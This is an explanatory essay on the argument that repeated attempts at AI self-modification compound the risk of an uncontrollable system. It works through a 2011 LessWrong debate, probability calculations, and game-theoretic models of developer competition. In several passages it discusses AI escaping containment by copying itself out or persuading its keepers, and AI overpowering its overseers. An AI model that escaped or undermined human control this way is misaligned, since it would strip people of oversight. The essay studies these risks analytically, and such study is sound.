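# Repeated self-modification by AI systems and the cumulative-probability argument

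## The argument and the 2011 exchange it comes from

The cumulative-probability argument concerns the risk from AI systems that can rewrite themselves. If one such system gets the chance to rewrite itself and does not take over the world, another will probably get the same chance later, and another after that. An estimate of the technology's danger should therefore include the chance that at least one attempt eventually produces a system nobody can control, which can be large after many attempts even if the chance for each one is small.

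Here, *self-modification* means that an AI system changes its own code, its weights (the numbers that determine how a neural network responds) or its scaffolding (the program around a model that gives it tools and instructions). The term excludes ordinary learning, though in the loosest sense any trained model has already modified itself, since every learning algorithm adjusts something in itself.

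*Recursive self-improvement* is a process in which each improvement to an AI system increases the capacity to make the next one, with or without human involvement. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Recursive Self-Improvement* says that a system's gains grow exponentially when it improves its own ability to improve, rather than linearly as when it merely improves itself. But if each improvement is harder to find than the last, the gains can shrink even though each one helps with the next. Yampolskiy (2015), a computer scientist who surveyed the literature on self-improving software, accordingly both defined the process and analyzed the limits that computation places on it.

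An *attempt* is one occasion when one system, or a developer using it, tries to start sustained self-improvement. It is a *success* if the system ends up beyond human control. Even a large improvement does not count if the system stays under control.

With those terms the argument runs:

1. At some point there will be an AI system that can rewrite itself.
2. The first attempt may fail, in the sense that the system does not end up beyond human control.
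3. Nothing reliably prevents a later attempt, by the same system or another.
4. The chance of success per attempt does not vanish as the attempts go on.
5. So the risk to worry about is the chance of at least one success over the whole series, which can be far larger than the chance for any single attempt.

The argument depends on premise 4 more than the premise's modest wording suggests, and the premise can fail in two ways. Developers might learn enough from each failure that the chance falls quickly from one attempt to the next, in which case the total probability can stay small even over an endless series. Or some fact about intelligence or computing might make every attempt fail, in which case repetition adds nothing, just as buying more tickets doesn't help in a lottery with no prize.

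### The thread of July 2011

The argument comes from the comments on *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. The post was about a report by the economist Robin Hanson on his debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The two had already argued over the same issues in late 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias, as LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* recounts. Yudkowsky argued that the first movers in an "intelligence explosion" would quickly control a much larger fraction of their world than the first farmers or industrialists did of theirs. Hanson thought it quite unlikely that one team could find an innovation powerful enough to take the team from tiny to ruling the world within a few weeks.

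Hanson's favourite precedent was Douglas Engelbart, whose story he tells in posts collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Engelbart saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better tools for building tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand professionals. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding, and the team dispersed without having displaced much. Hanson's explanation was that most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate from a large community of builders and users.

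Both men were arguing about how the first mover would fare. One commenter in the thread thought this mattered less than it seemed, writing that the speed of self-improvement makes no difference in the long run unless some force can and does stop it "every single time" someone creates a dangerous AI with the power to self-modify. On this view, Engelbart's failure is weak evidence of how the fiftieth team to try would fare. Hanson, however, believed that Engelbart failed for a reason that would make the fiftieth team fail too, which would make his failure much more informative.

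The commenter was answering Alexander Kruel, who posted as XiXiDu. Kruel had written that Yudkowsky put the existential risk from AI at 5% or more, that Hanson only needed to show that a figure above 5% was unreasonable, and that Hanson seemed to have done so. The commenter pointed to a short argument, posted some time before, that human survival depends on "Friendly" AI, meaning AI with goals that are safe for people. The argument consists of four claims, each assuming the one before it. Kruel answered them one by one.

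| Claim | The commenter | Kruel |
|---|---|---|
| A | If humanity survives long enough, someone will write a self-modifying program that has, or can develop, human-level intelligence. | Possible in principle, but perhaps not with limited resources. |
| B | The program would improve itself until people could no longer predict its actions in any detail. | Not a reasonable assumption; he doubted that intelligence can work on itself efficiently. |
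| C | It could escape from any box people put it in. | Agreed: even human prisoners can persuade their guards. |
| D | It could wipe out humanity if it "wanted" to. | Most designs, he thought, would not try to expand without limit. |

Claim D is about what the program could do, but a disaster also requires that the program have goals that lead to one. That would be a fifth claim, which is not on the list, and it is the one Kruel's reply to Claim D addresses.

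The commenter rated Claim A as close to certain and asked whether Kruel would give each of the others "easily more than .5". If B, C and D each have a probability of exactly 50%, the chance that all three hold is 12.5%. The risk would then be below 5% only if the chance that the program has destructive goals were under 40%. Someone who gives B, C and D only 30% each gets 2.7%, which is below 5% even before accounting for goals. The series of attempts matters for this reader, because two independent attempts at those odds bring the total chance above 5%.

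The commenter proposed looking at "the cumulative chance for Claim B, Claim C, and perhaps even D". These claims have to hold together for the same system. If one system became unpredictable and a different, quite predictable one got out of its box, that would not support the argument. The chance that accumulates is therefore the chance of all the claims holding for one system, which grows more slowly than the separate tallies that the commenter's wording might suggest. Claim C already uses some of this cumulative reasoning. The commenter allowed that certain forms of encryption might hold a system, but saw no credible scenario in which people sufficiently encrypt every self-modifying AI forever.

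The commenter's reason for expecting the attempts to continue came from Kruel, who had conceded that if careful developers spend too long on systems with built-in limits in space and time, someone ignorant of the danger will launch a system without those limits. The commenter applied the same principle to every other precaution, and also doubted the ability of humanity, including the people who might write the second or third such system, to learn from its mistakes. That doubt is most of the support for premise 4 in the thread. Because it is about people, it doesn't rule out an obstacle that stops every system.

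Kruel also objected that learning, as humans do it, is far from enough to lift a mind above its own level "on your own". The commenter answered that a system would also need to be able to modify itself and to "take 20 or fail and keep going". In role-playing games, a player who takes 20 skips the dice and counts as having rolled the highest number, because a player with plenty of time could keep trying until it came up. The rule applies only where failure carries no penalty, and an AI system that fails in plain view might well bring on restrictions that stop the next one. The commenter then said that the phrase "on your own" obscured the issue, because once one system had been given a chance and had not taken over, there was no realistic way to stop another from trying at some point. The commenter complained that Kruel had "yet to engage with the cumulative probability argument".

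The commenter estimated the chance that AI destroys humanity, if nobody works out a theory of Friendly AI, at somewhat under 40%, but was arguing for now only that it exceeds 5%. The commenter allowed that the risk might stay within 5% if safe AI turns out to be easy once any general AI is possible, if humanity destroys itself by other means first, or if some force stops every dangerous system.

Kruel's main answer was that the argument is appealing because it is vague. He wrote that specifying what "recursive self-improvement" must mean for it to threaten humanity makes the case strongly *conjunctive*, because many conditions have to hold together and each one lowers the odds. He was right about a single attempt, as the multiplication above shows. But a series of attempts is *disjunctive*, since any one of them would be enough. A long list of conditions for each attempt doesn't change that,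 but it does lower the chance per attempt, so the number of attempts and whether they fail for the same reason become more important.

His other worry is harder to answer. Kruel had tried to put numbers on his own beliefs and did not trust the result. He said that if nobody had studied the safety of particle accelerators, a few convincing blog posts might lead him to give a powerful one a 20% chance of destroying the universe, and he would be wrong by many orders of magnitude. An estimate of the chance per attempt could be wrong in the same way. If the true figure is ten thousand times smaller than the guess, it takes roughly ten thousand times as many attempts to reach the same cumulative risk.

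Another participant questioned the picture of a single AI. Hanson expected brain emulations, software copies of human minds that might number in the trillions, and the four claims seemed to leave them out. The commenter replied that Claim A covered emulations and that the number of systems was almost irrelevant, because someone would eventually give one of them, or a group with shared goals, enough computing power to pull ahead. The commenter conceded that ordinary emulations would think faster than biological humans and might catch a self-modifying system in time, which would lower the risk. But the commenter argued that this would work only if effective self-modification required vast resources, since otherwise any of the trillions of emulations could do it.

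### Three kinds of attempt

The exchange refers to three kinds of event without distinguishing them. Claims A and B are about a program rewriting itself, Claim C is about an escape, and "every single time" refers to the occasions on which people create a dangerous system. Any of these could be counted as an attempt, but different evidence bears on each.

A system may rewrite itself without being asked. Whether it does depends on whether it has access to its own code or weights, whether it can improve them, and whether anything in its goals leads it to try.

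**Developers use AI to build its successor.** The system needs to be competent at the work it is given, but it needs no ambitions of its own. This is the older idea. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, quotes the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all such activities could design better machines. The phrase is also used this way now. In June 2026 Willison (2026) quoted a thread in which Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, wrote of "recursive AI self improvement" and meant AI companies using their best models for frontier research. Rather than slow this down, Howard wanted as many people as possible to be able to do it, which would mean more attempts.

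A system trying to escape control might copy itself to an outside computer or persuade someone to give it access. Neither requires it to have improved itself first, as Kruel's example of the prisoners shows.

Evidence about one of these does not settle the others. Even if no AI system ever tries to rewrite itself unasked, developers may still order the rewriting, and the series would continue. If a company takes its models through ten generations, each of which helps to build the next, that is good evidence that attempts are frequent, but if people kept control throughout, all ten were failures in the sense defined above. An escape shows that a particular barrier was weak, but not whether the escaped system could improve itself. Nor would a low cumulative probability mean that AI is safe in general. As a reader of the LessWrong essay *Why I am skeptical of an intelligence explosion* pointed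 out, AI can be dangerous without any recursive self-improvement.

The number of attempts also depends on which event is counted. Suppose a company runs a thousand copies of one model for a year and uses them to build one successor. There is one attempt if the event is a development project, a thousand if it is a copy having an opportunity to rewrite itself, and possibly none if it is an escape. The thousand copies share their weights, though, and will tend to behave alike. The chance per attempt has to refer to the same event as the count. If an analyst estimates a small chance per project and applies it to every copy, the calculated risk can be nearly a thousand times too high.

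## The chance of at least one success in many independent attempts

Suppose that every attempt has the same chance p of success, and that the outcome of one attempt has no effect on any other. At least one success could mean one, two or fifty of them, so adding up all the ways to succeed is laborious. It is easier to find the chance that every attempt fails and subtract it from 1:

1. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p.
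2. Two independent attempts both fail with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p).
3. All of n independent attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.
4. At least one of them succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 1%, a hundred attempts all fail with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of at least one success. That chance first exceeds 50% at the 69th attempt and is 95% after 300 attempts.

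Multiplying p by the number of attempts gives a good approximation of the chance of at least one success while the product is small. For ten attempts at 1%, it gives 10%, and the true chance is 9.6%. For a hundred attempts it gives 100%, which is too high because multiplying counts a series with two successes twice.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 300 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
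|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 26% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 9.5% |

For small p, it takes about 0.7/p attempts to reach an even chance of at least one success, and about 3/p to reach a 95% chance. So even if we are sure that p is tiny, we know little about the total probability without some idea of the number of attempts. These figures assume that the attempts are independent. If one obstacle could stop them all, the true total is lower.

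Sceptics have used figures near 1%, but not always for a single attempt. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, Kruel doubted that the probability of an intelligence explosion (runaway recursive self-improvement) is "easily larger than 1%". He meant the chance that it happens at all, which already includes every attempt, so using his figure as p in the formula would count the repetition twice. A total of 1% over a hundred attempts corresponds to a p of about 0.01%. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* gave less than 1% for "an actual single AI" suddenly taking over the world, and added that even 1% would be serious. The quoted phrase could mean any given AI or one AI out of all those ever built, and the two readings give very different totals over a long series.

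### "Take 20"

The commenter in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* wanted a self-modifying system to be able to "take 20", the role-playing rule that gives a patient player the best possible roll. A twenty-sided die shows 20 on 5% of rolls, so the chance of at least one 20 in twenty rolls is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. It takes 59 rolls to raise that chance to 95%. Players need twenty rolls on average to get a 20, but the rule guarantees them one after twenty.

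The "take 20" rule assumes that failure carries no penalty, so it fits a single self-modifying system badly. A bad change may leave the system unable to make the next one, so it can keep trying until it succeeds only if something restores the earlier version. A series of different systems doesn't need this, because another developer can start again after the first system ruins itself.

### When the chance changes from one attempt to the next

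Nothing requires p to stay the same. If the separate chances are p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

Whether the chance of at least one success approaches certainty over an endless series depends on the sum of the separate chances. An attempt that succeeds with chance p fails with chance 1 − p, which is at most e⁻ᵖ, where e is about 2.718, so the chance that every attempt fails is at most e raised to minus the sum. If the sum grows without limit, that chance approaches zero. If the sum levels off, the chances from some point on add up to less than 1. The chance of at least one success among those later attempts can't exceed their sum, so there is some chance that they all fail. As long as no earlier attempt was certain to succeed, there is then some chance that the whole series never produces a success.

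Suppose the first attempt has a 10% chance of success, and the chance halves with each further attempt, to 5%, 2.5% and so on. The chances add up to 20%, and the chance of at least one success over the endless series is about 19%. The first three attempts account for nearly 17 of those 19 percentage points. If developers learned this quickly from failure, the number of later attempts would hardly matter.

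Slower learning gives a different answer. Suppose the chance of success is again 10% on the first attempt, then half that on the second, a third of it on the third, and so on to a hundredth of it on the hundredth and beyond. These chances also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so the chance of at least one success approaches 100% as attempts continue. It rises slowly, though, reaching about 41% after a hundred attempts, 53% after a thousand, 76% after a million and 95% only after some five trillion.

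The commenter's argument therefore doesn't require p to be constant. It holds if the chance of success per attempt stays above some fixed positive number, however small, or if that chance falls slowly enough. But a mathematical guarantee of eventual success can be worthless in practice if success takes trillions of attempts.

The chance of success per attempt could also rise, since later systems will presumably be more capable. If it starts at 0.1% and doubles each time, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts is 23%, and nearly half of that comes from the eighth. An observer who saw the first five fail would have learned very little about the sixth, since five failures in a row were 97% likely.

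### "Eventually" and "within 20 years"

The formula counts attempts but doesn't include time, so an analyst can turn "eventually" into a forecast only with a rate of attempts. With p at 1%, one attempt a year gives an 18% chance of at least one success within 20 years, and five a year give 63%. If attempts begin at one a year and the rate doubles every five years, the 75 attempts made in 20 years give a 53% chance.

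Two published estimates can differ widely without contradicting each other if only one has a date. The 2011 commenter put the chance of humanity's destruction at somewhat under 40%, but gave no date. In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at roughly 5%. According to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of his report, a year later he raised this to more than 10%. A steady yearly risk that gives 5% over the 49 years to 2070 would reach 40% after nearly five centuries. Someone who held both views would therefore have much less reason to hurry than the 40% alone suggests. The risk need not be steady, though, and it would reach 40% sooner if attempts became more frequent or more capable.

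### What goes into the chance for one attempt

So far p has been a single number, but several things have to happen for an attempt to succeed. In another LessWrong discussion, one participant asked what share of human-level AI systems would successfully improve themselves, and another answered with three guesses. About 75% of systems would modify themselves, because a quarter of projects would forbid it. Of the systems that did, 95% would first make a backup. Perhaps half of the methods for comparing a new version with the backup would keep the improvements and discard the harmful changes. The product is 0.75 × 0.95 × 0.5, or about 35%.

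The same participant expected people to keep building such systems until one improved itself. On these numbers, they would need only seven independent systems for a 95% chance of at least one success.

Each of the guesses is open to challenge. A critic pointed out that an AI fixed in a silicon chip with a set amount of memory couldn't improve itself unless it was already very clever. The participant replied that hard-wiring was one way to forbid self-modification, so the remaining 25% already covered it. The critic answered that self-modification may not happen even where nobody has thought about it. If so, 75% is too high, because a system needs some means of changing itself, which the absence of a ban doesn't provide.

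The third guess matters most. The participant who had asked the question thought that if people could rewire their own neurons, more than 99% would either damage themselves by accident or just stimulate their own pleasure. If AI systems were that bad at choosing changes, the third guess would fall from 50% to 1%, and the product would fall fifty-fold, from 35% to 0.7%. The participant attributed the human failure rate to human habits of thought and acknowledged that AI systems might do far better. Neither the 50% nor the 1% came from an experiment.

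Even if the 35% estimate is right, it is the chance that a system improves itself, which is not enough to count as a success here. A program that makes itself 10% faster and goes on doing its job has passed all three stages. For people to lose control, the system must also keep improving until it can outmatch those in charge of it, its goals must lead it to resist them, and their safeguards must fail. If, purely for illustration, these have chances of 10%, 30% and 50%, each given the ones before it, multiplying them by 35% gives a p of about 0.5%. The cumulative probability over a hundred attempts is then 41%, which is still high, but using 35% as p would give 99% after only ten.

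### The dispute over "conjunctive" and "disjunctive"

Kruel complained in the 2011 thread that the case for danger needs many conditions to be true at once. He developed this objection in *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?*, using the prediction that Mary will buy something at the supermarket. The prediction sounds likely if one lists reasons that would each be enough, such as that she is hungry, is thirsty or needs a coffee machine, but less likely if one lists conditions that must all be true, such as that she has money, she needs something and the shop is open. Kruel added that he didn't even know whether Mary was a human or a dog. He thought that people who warned of AI risk listed the reasons and ignored the conditions.

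Kruel quotes a draft in which Luke Muehlhauser of the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, compared an intelligence explosion to the evolution of eyes, which can happen by many paths. Yudkowsky had offered three partly separate grounds for a sudden takeoff in *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*. Computers that do computer research could speed up their own progress. Human brains are similar in design to chimpanzee brains but far more powerful, so small changes may bring large gains. The human brain has only four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, whereas an AI's computing power might suddenly increase a thousandfold. Yudkowsky thought that a sudden takeoff could occur even if only one of the three held.

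These are different routes by which a single attempt could go far, so they raise one of the factors in p. If each of three independent routes had a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works would be 49%. The commenter's argument was about the number of attempts people make, which is a separate matter.

In a later post, *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, Kruel listed five premises for what he called "FOOM", a fast and dangerous self-improvement:

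1. It is logically possible.
2. It is physically possible.
3. It is economically feasible.
4. It is the default outcome of creating artificial general intelligence (AI with the breadth of human ability).
5. People will develop such intelligence quickly.

Kruel wrote the probability of FOOM as the probability that all five conditions hold. The first three are facts about the world, and if any of them is false, no number of attempts will produce FOOM. But the fourth is stronger than it needs to be when there are many attempts. Kruel argued that a dangerous AI's makers would have to be skilled enough to build something that could take over the universe, yet forget to limit the time, space and energy it may use. That is a good reason to think the outcome is unusual. But an outcome with a 1% chance in each attempt, though far from the default, has a 63% chance of occurring at least once in a hundred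 independent attempts.

A reader of Kruel's earlier post called the whole question a false dichotomy, since logic allows anyone to write the same event either way. Consider two attempts, each with stages A, B and C. A success requires

(A₁ and B₁ and C₁) or (A₂ and B₂ and C₂).

Multiplying out the same event gives nine conditions that must all hold: A₁ or A₂, A₁ or B₂, A₁ or C₂, and so on for every pairing of a stage from the first attempt with one from the second. The probability is the same, although nine conditions look much more demanding than two alternatives. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a similar point from the sceptical side in an interview that Kruel quotes, saying that one can rephrase any prediction to sound like a long string of conditions.

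The labels therefore can't settle how likely the event is, but each does describe part of the calculation. If an attempt has k stages with chances s₁ to sₖ, each given the ones before it, then over n independent attempts with the same chances the cumulative probability is

1 − (1 − s₁ × s₂ × … × sₖ)ⁿ.

Kruel was describing the chance that a single attempt succeeds, which is the product inside the brackets, and the commenter was describing the number of attempts, which is the exponent. If an attempt has four necessary stages, each with a 30% chance of success, p is about 0.8%, and the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts is 56%. If Kruel finds a fifth necessary stage, also at 30%, that chance drops to 22%, and it would take about 330 attempts to bring it back to 56%. A new necessary condition therefore substantially weakens the argument, and the reply that there will be many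 attempts answers it only if there will be enough of them to offset the lower p.

### Does multiplying stages make the chance too small?

Long products of this kind face a well-known objection. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican presidential nominee. He gave each a 50% chance and put the overall chance at 2%. Trump passed the first four. On Silver's figures, Trump then had a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave him 74%. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky blamed this style of reasoning, which he thought nobody should use, and identified three errors in it.

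The first mistake is to forget that each stage needs a *conditional* probability, the chance that it holds given that all the earlier ones did. A candidate who has won four rounds, for example, is probably stronger than first thought. A careless reader could make this mistake with Kruel's first three premises. Whatever is economically feasible must also be physically and logically possible, so the chance that all three premises hold is the chance of the third, economic feasibility. A reader who gave each premise 50% and multiplied would get 12.5%, when the right answer is 50%. Something can be physically and logically possible without being economically feasible. Kruel's example is half a gram of antimatter, which could match the Hiroshima bomb but by his estimate would take two billion years to produce. Kruel's formula is correct because it uses the probability that the premises hold together.

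The second error is to treat a stage as necessary when there is a way around it. The 35% estimate leaves out every system that modifies itself without a backup, but counting all of them as successes would add less than four percentage points. The error matters more for Kruel's fifth premise. He argued that slow development would let people learn from small mistakes, which would lower the chance of disaster but not to zero. Multiplying the probabilities therefore leaves out whatever danger remains when progress is slow.

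The third error comes from people's reluctance to give extreme probabilities. If people won't go above 80% for any single stage, their estimate for ten stages will be at most about 11%, even if every stage is nearly certain. A sceptic can therefore lower the estimate by adding more stages.

Carlsmith's 5% is a useful test because he reached it by multiplying the probabilities of six premises, which average about 61% each. If each should have been ten points higher, the product would have been 12%, so a modest bias at every stage could more than halve the result. A critic in the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected that 5% amounts to 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seemed "an awful lot of confidence". Carlsmith granted that multiplying stages is risky, but he thought that not breaking a claim into stages can hide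 how many things it requires. He also added an appendix that restated the argument with fewer premises.

That seems the right response, because the multiplication itself is valid. The probability that several things all happen is always the product of the conditional probabilities. Yudkowsky's worst example of the fallacy was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the odds that cryonics will work, but Kaufman replied that his figures had been conditional all along. Another participant recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgement Project, a forecasting tournament, routinely broke questions into stages. One surprising election doesn't show that the method usually gives low answers. The objection is a good reason to check the inputs and compare the product with a direct estimate of the whole, but it can't show by itself that a particular p is too small.

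Overestimates can be just as large. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that adding up many slightly overestimated alternatives can make almost anything look likely. The same can happen with a long series of attempts. If the true p is 0.3% and an analyst uses 1%, the total over a hundred attempts rises from 26% to 63%. Reluctance to give extreme numbers also pushes the total up. A person asked directly for the chance per attempt may balk at 0.01% and say 1% to be safe, which raises the total over a hundred attempts from 1% to 63%. Someone who works through the stages of an attempt can reach a very small number without having to propose it directly.

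The chance that every attempt fails, (1 − p)ⁿ, is a product of many factors, so the first error Yudkowsky describes can occur here too. The hundredth factor should be the chance that the hundredth attempt fails given that the previous ninety-nine failed. If those failures are a reason to expect another, that factor is higher than the first, and the chance of at least one success is lower than the formula's 63%.

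## Why developers would go on building systems that modify themselves

The formula takes the number of attempts as given, and premise 3 of the argument is only that nothing reliably prevents another attempt. The lack of a barrier doesn't give anyone a reason to make one. Nothing prevented people from going back to the Moon after 1972, but nobody went for half a century, because the trip cost more than anyone would pay.

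The forum participant who gave the 35% estimate expected people to keep building human-level AI systems until one improved itself. But if the improved system stayed under control, its makers would have a better system and more reason to repeat the process. If the participant is right about people's motives, they would keep building such systems well past the first improvement.

### What makes another attempt worthwhile

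The participant gave no reasons, but developers have since given some. In its post *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, says that automating AI research could make advanced AI cheaper, strengthen defences against dangerous AI agents, and help with alignment, the work of giving AI systems goals that are safe for people. The hope of help with alignment gives even people who fear the technology a reason to build it. OpenAI also admits in the post that it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

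Developers also have a reason to continue because they already have the computers. When OpenAI restricted work on its most capable model in August 2026, other models used more computing power, which offset about 85% of the drop in the workloads the company analysed.

Competition gives developers another reason to continue. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* argues that the first company to automate AI research stands to gain a decisive advantage, which is a strong incentive to take people out of the process. If so, competition increases the number of attempts in the formula, and it may also increase the chance of success per attempt, since a developer in a hurry supervises less. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has argued that if one company paused alone, it would only change who leads.

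That argument is plausible because the leading companies' models are close in quality. Stanford HAI's yearly index of AI progress (2026) gives ratings based on people's votes between pairs of answers. In March 2026, Anthropic's best model had 1,503 points, xAI's 1,495, Google's 1,494 and OpenAI's 1,481. Under the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer the leader to the fourth-place model only about 53% of the time. They would prefer it to the model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, which had 1,424 points, about 61% of the time. If an American company stopped, several competitors with nearly equal models would remain, and not all of them answer to the same government.

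Methods also spread, and some of the work now takes very little effort. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer describes asking an AI system, as an ordinary user, to train the largest language model it could from scratch. It did so from a single prompt, and when he asked for improvements, it tried and tested several, apparently with some success. The new model was far less capable than the system that made it, mainly because little computing power was available. A careless count of attempts at self-modification would include this experiment, even though it added almost nothing to the risk.

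The attempts that matter need far more computing power, but they don't necessarily need secret knowledge. According to Stanford HAI, the best model with openly published weights was only 3.3% behind the best closed one in March 2026, although the gap had grown from 0.5% in August 2024. Besides the large companies, Conitzer names four young ones that are pursuing recursive self-improvement or related work. Anthropic clearly worries about imitation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, wrote *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and might give others a roadmap for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*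 (2026).

A failure that does no harm can also encourage the next attempt, and this is partly reasonable. Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that each attempt carries a 10% chance of disaster or no chance at all. It would then estimate the risk of the first attempt at 5%. After ten harmless attempts, it should lower the probability that attempts are dangerous from 50% to about 26%, which puts the risk of the eleventh at about 2.6%. A developer that considered 5% slightly too much risk for the expected gain might accept 2.6%.

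The inference from ten harmless attempts to a harmless eleventh is sound only if the eleventh system is like the first ten. If it is much more capable, their record is weak evidence about it. Anyone deciding whether to make an eleventh attempt must have seen ten harmless ones, because a successful attempt would have ended human control over that decision. Even if each attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding, ten in a row will be harmless 35% of the time.

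### The unilateralist's curse

These reasons could persuade even a developer that had judged the danger correctly, but some developers will misjudge it. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg showed that when many well-meaning actors can each take a step alone, errors of judgment make the step more likely than it should be.

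In their model, the step has the same value V for everyone, but nobody knows V. Each actor estimates it with some random error and takes the step if the estimate is above zero. The step goes untaken only if every estimate is below zero, so the most optimistic actor in effect decides for all of them. If F is the chance that a single actor's estimate falls below zero, the chance that at least one of m independent actors goes ahead is

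1 − Fᵐ.

This has the same form as the earlier formula for cumulative probability, but it gives the chance that somebody makes an attempt rather than the chance that an attempt succeeds.

Suppose V is −1, so the step is harmful, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single actor will wrongly go ahead 16% of the time. The chance that at least one actor does so is 58% with five actors and 82% with ten, though nobody is reckless and most of them judge correctly. The proposed remedy is for each actor to give weight to what the others think. If the five agreed to take the step only when at least three favoured it, the chance of going ahead would fall to 3%.

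AI companies fit the model imperfectly. They read the same research and hire one another's staff, so their errors are probably related. If all five actors made the same error, the chance would be 16%, the same as for one actor. Better information would also lower the chance, since halving the errors reduces the five-actor figure from 58% to 11%. But the model does explain why a failed attempt might not end the series, since the failure would have to discourage every developer able to try, including the most optimistic.

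### Conitzer's game

In the unilateralist's curse, everyone wants the same outcome and only their estimates differ. Conitzer analysed the reverse case, in which two players agree about the danger but each pursues its own interests. At an AI safety event in October 2026, some people described recursive self-improvement as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly but both would be better off if neither did. Others there disagreed, and Conitzer built a small game to see when the description is true.

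Each player, which could be a company or a country, either starts recursive self-improvement or waits. Starting brings a benefit of 1 to the player that starts and nothing to the other. It also causes expected damage r to both players. The payoffs then depend on whether a second process adds to the damage:

| | Both start | Only one starts | Both wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks add up | 1 − 2r each | 1 − r for the starter, −r for the other | 0 each |
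| Risks don't add up | 1 − r each | 1 − r for the starter, −r for the other | 0 each |

If the risks add up, starting is better than waiting by 1 − r, whatever the other player does, so both players start if r is below 1 and wait if it is above 1. When r is between ½ and 1, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. In Conitzer's example with r at ¾, both start and each ends up with −½, although each would have had 0 if both had waited. With r at ¼, both start and each gains ½, so there is no dilemma. With r at 3/2, starting does a player more harm than good, so even a selfish player waits.

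The number r is the chance of disaster multiplied by the size of the loss, measured relative to the benefit of starting. If an attempt has a 1% chance of causing disaster and each player values the loss at 60 times the benefit, r is 0.6, and both players start even though each expects a net loss of 0.2 times the benefit. At that chance, a player waits only if it values the loss at more than 100 times the benefit. A company that counts only its own losses will also use a smaller r than the public would, because most of the people who would suffer are not players.

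If the risks don't add up, a player whose rival has started should always start, because starting brings the benefit without adding to the danger the rival has already created. A player whose rival waits should start only if r is below 1. When r is above 1, there are therefore two stable outcomes, both players waiting and both starting. If r is 3/2, each player gets 0 when both wait and −½ when both start, while a player that waits alone gets −3/2. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, in which players do best by cooperating but cooperate only if they trust each other to do the same.

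Conitzer imagines two neighbours in a duplex that may be extremely flammable. Either could burn down the whole house by lighting a candle, so if one is going to light candles anyway, the other may as well enjoy them too. Conitzer thinks habit could lead both to light them. For years they lit tiny candles and nothing happened, and when only large ones are on sale, each still expects the other to light them. He suggests that AI developers may be in a similar position, used to everyone building less ambitious systems.

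He expects the truth to lie between the two versions. Suppose the second process adds half as much damage as the first. If r is between 1 and 2, there are two stable outcomes, one where both players wait and one where both start. If r is above 2, neither player should start. So the argument that "they will do it anyway" holds only if an extra attempt adds little enough danger.

This limits how much the game supports the cumulative-probability argument. Players have the strongest reason to join in when the risks don't add up, but then repetition adds no danger. If the risks do add up, repetition is dangerous, but a player that considers the loss bad enough has good reason to stop even if its rival continues. The argument is strongest in the middle of the range, where the danger of a single attempt looks acceptable to the developer making it but further attempts still add to the total.

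Waiting is harder when the players disagree about r. Suppose the risks are not additive, and an optimist thinks r is ½ while a pessimist thinks it is 3/2. The optimist starts whatever its rival does. The pessimist would have been content to wait if the optimist had waited, but once the optimist starts, the pessimist does better by starting as well.

Anthropic's behaviour is consistent with both a Prisoner's Dilemma and a Stag Hunt. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, while METR's reviewers were inside the company studying how far it had sped up. A player in a Prisoner's Dilemma would ask everyone to stop and meanwhile carry on, and so would a player in a Stag Hunt that didn't trust the others to wait. We could tell the two apart only after an agreement, which the Prisoner's Dilemma player would be tempted to break and the Stag Hunt player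 would keep if it trusted the others.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

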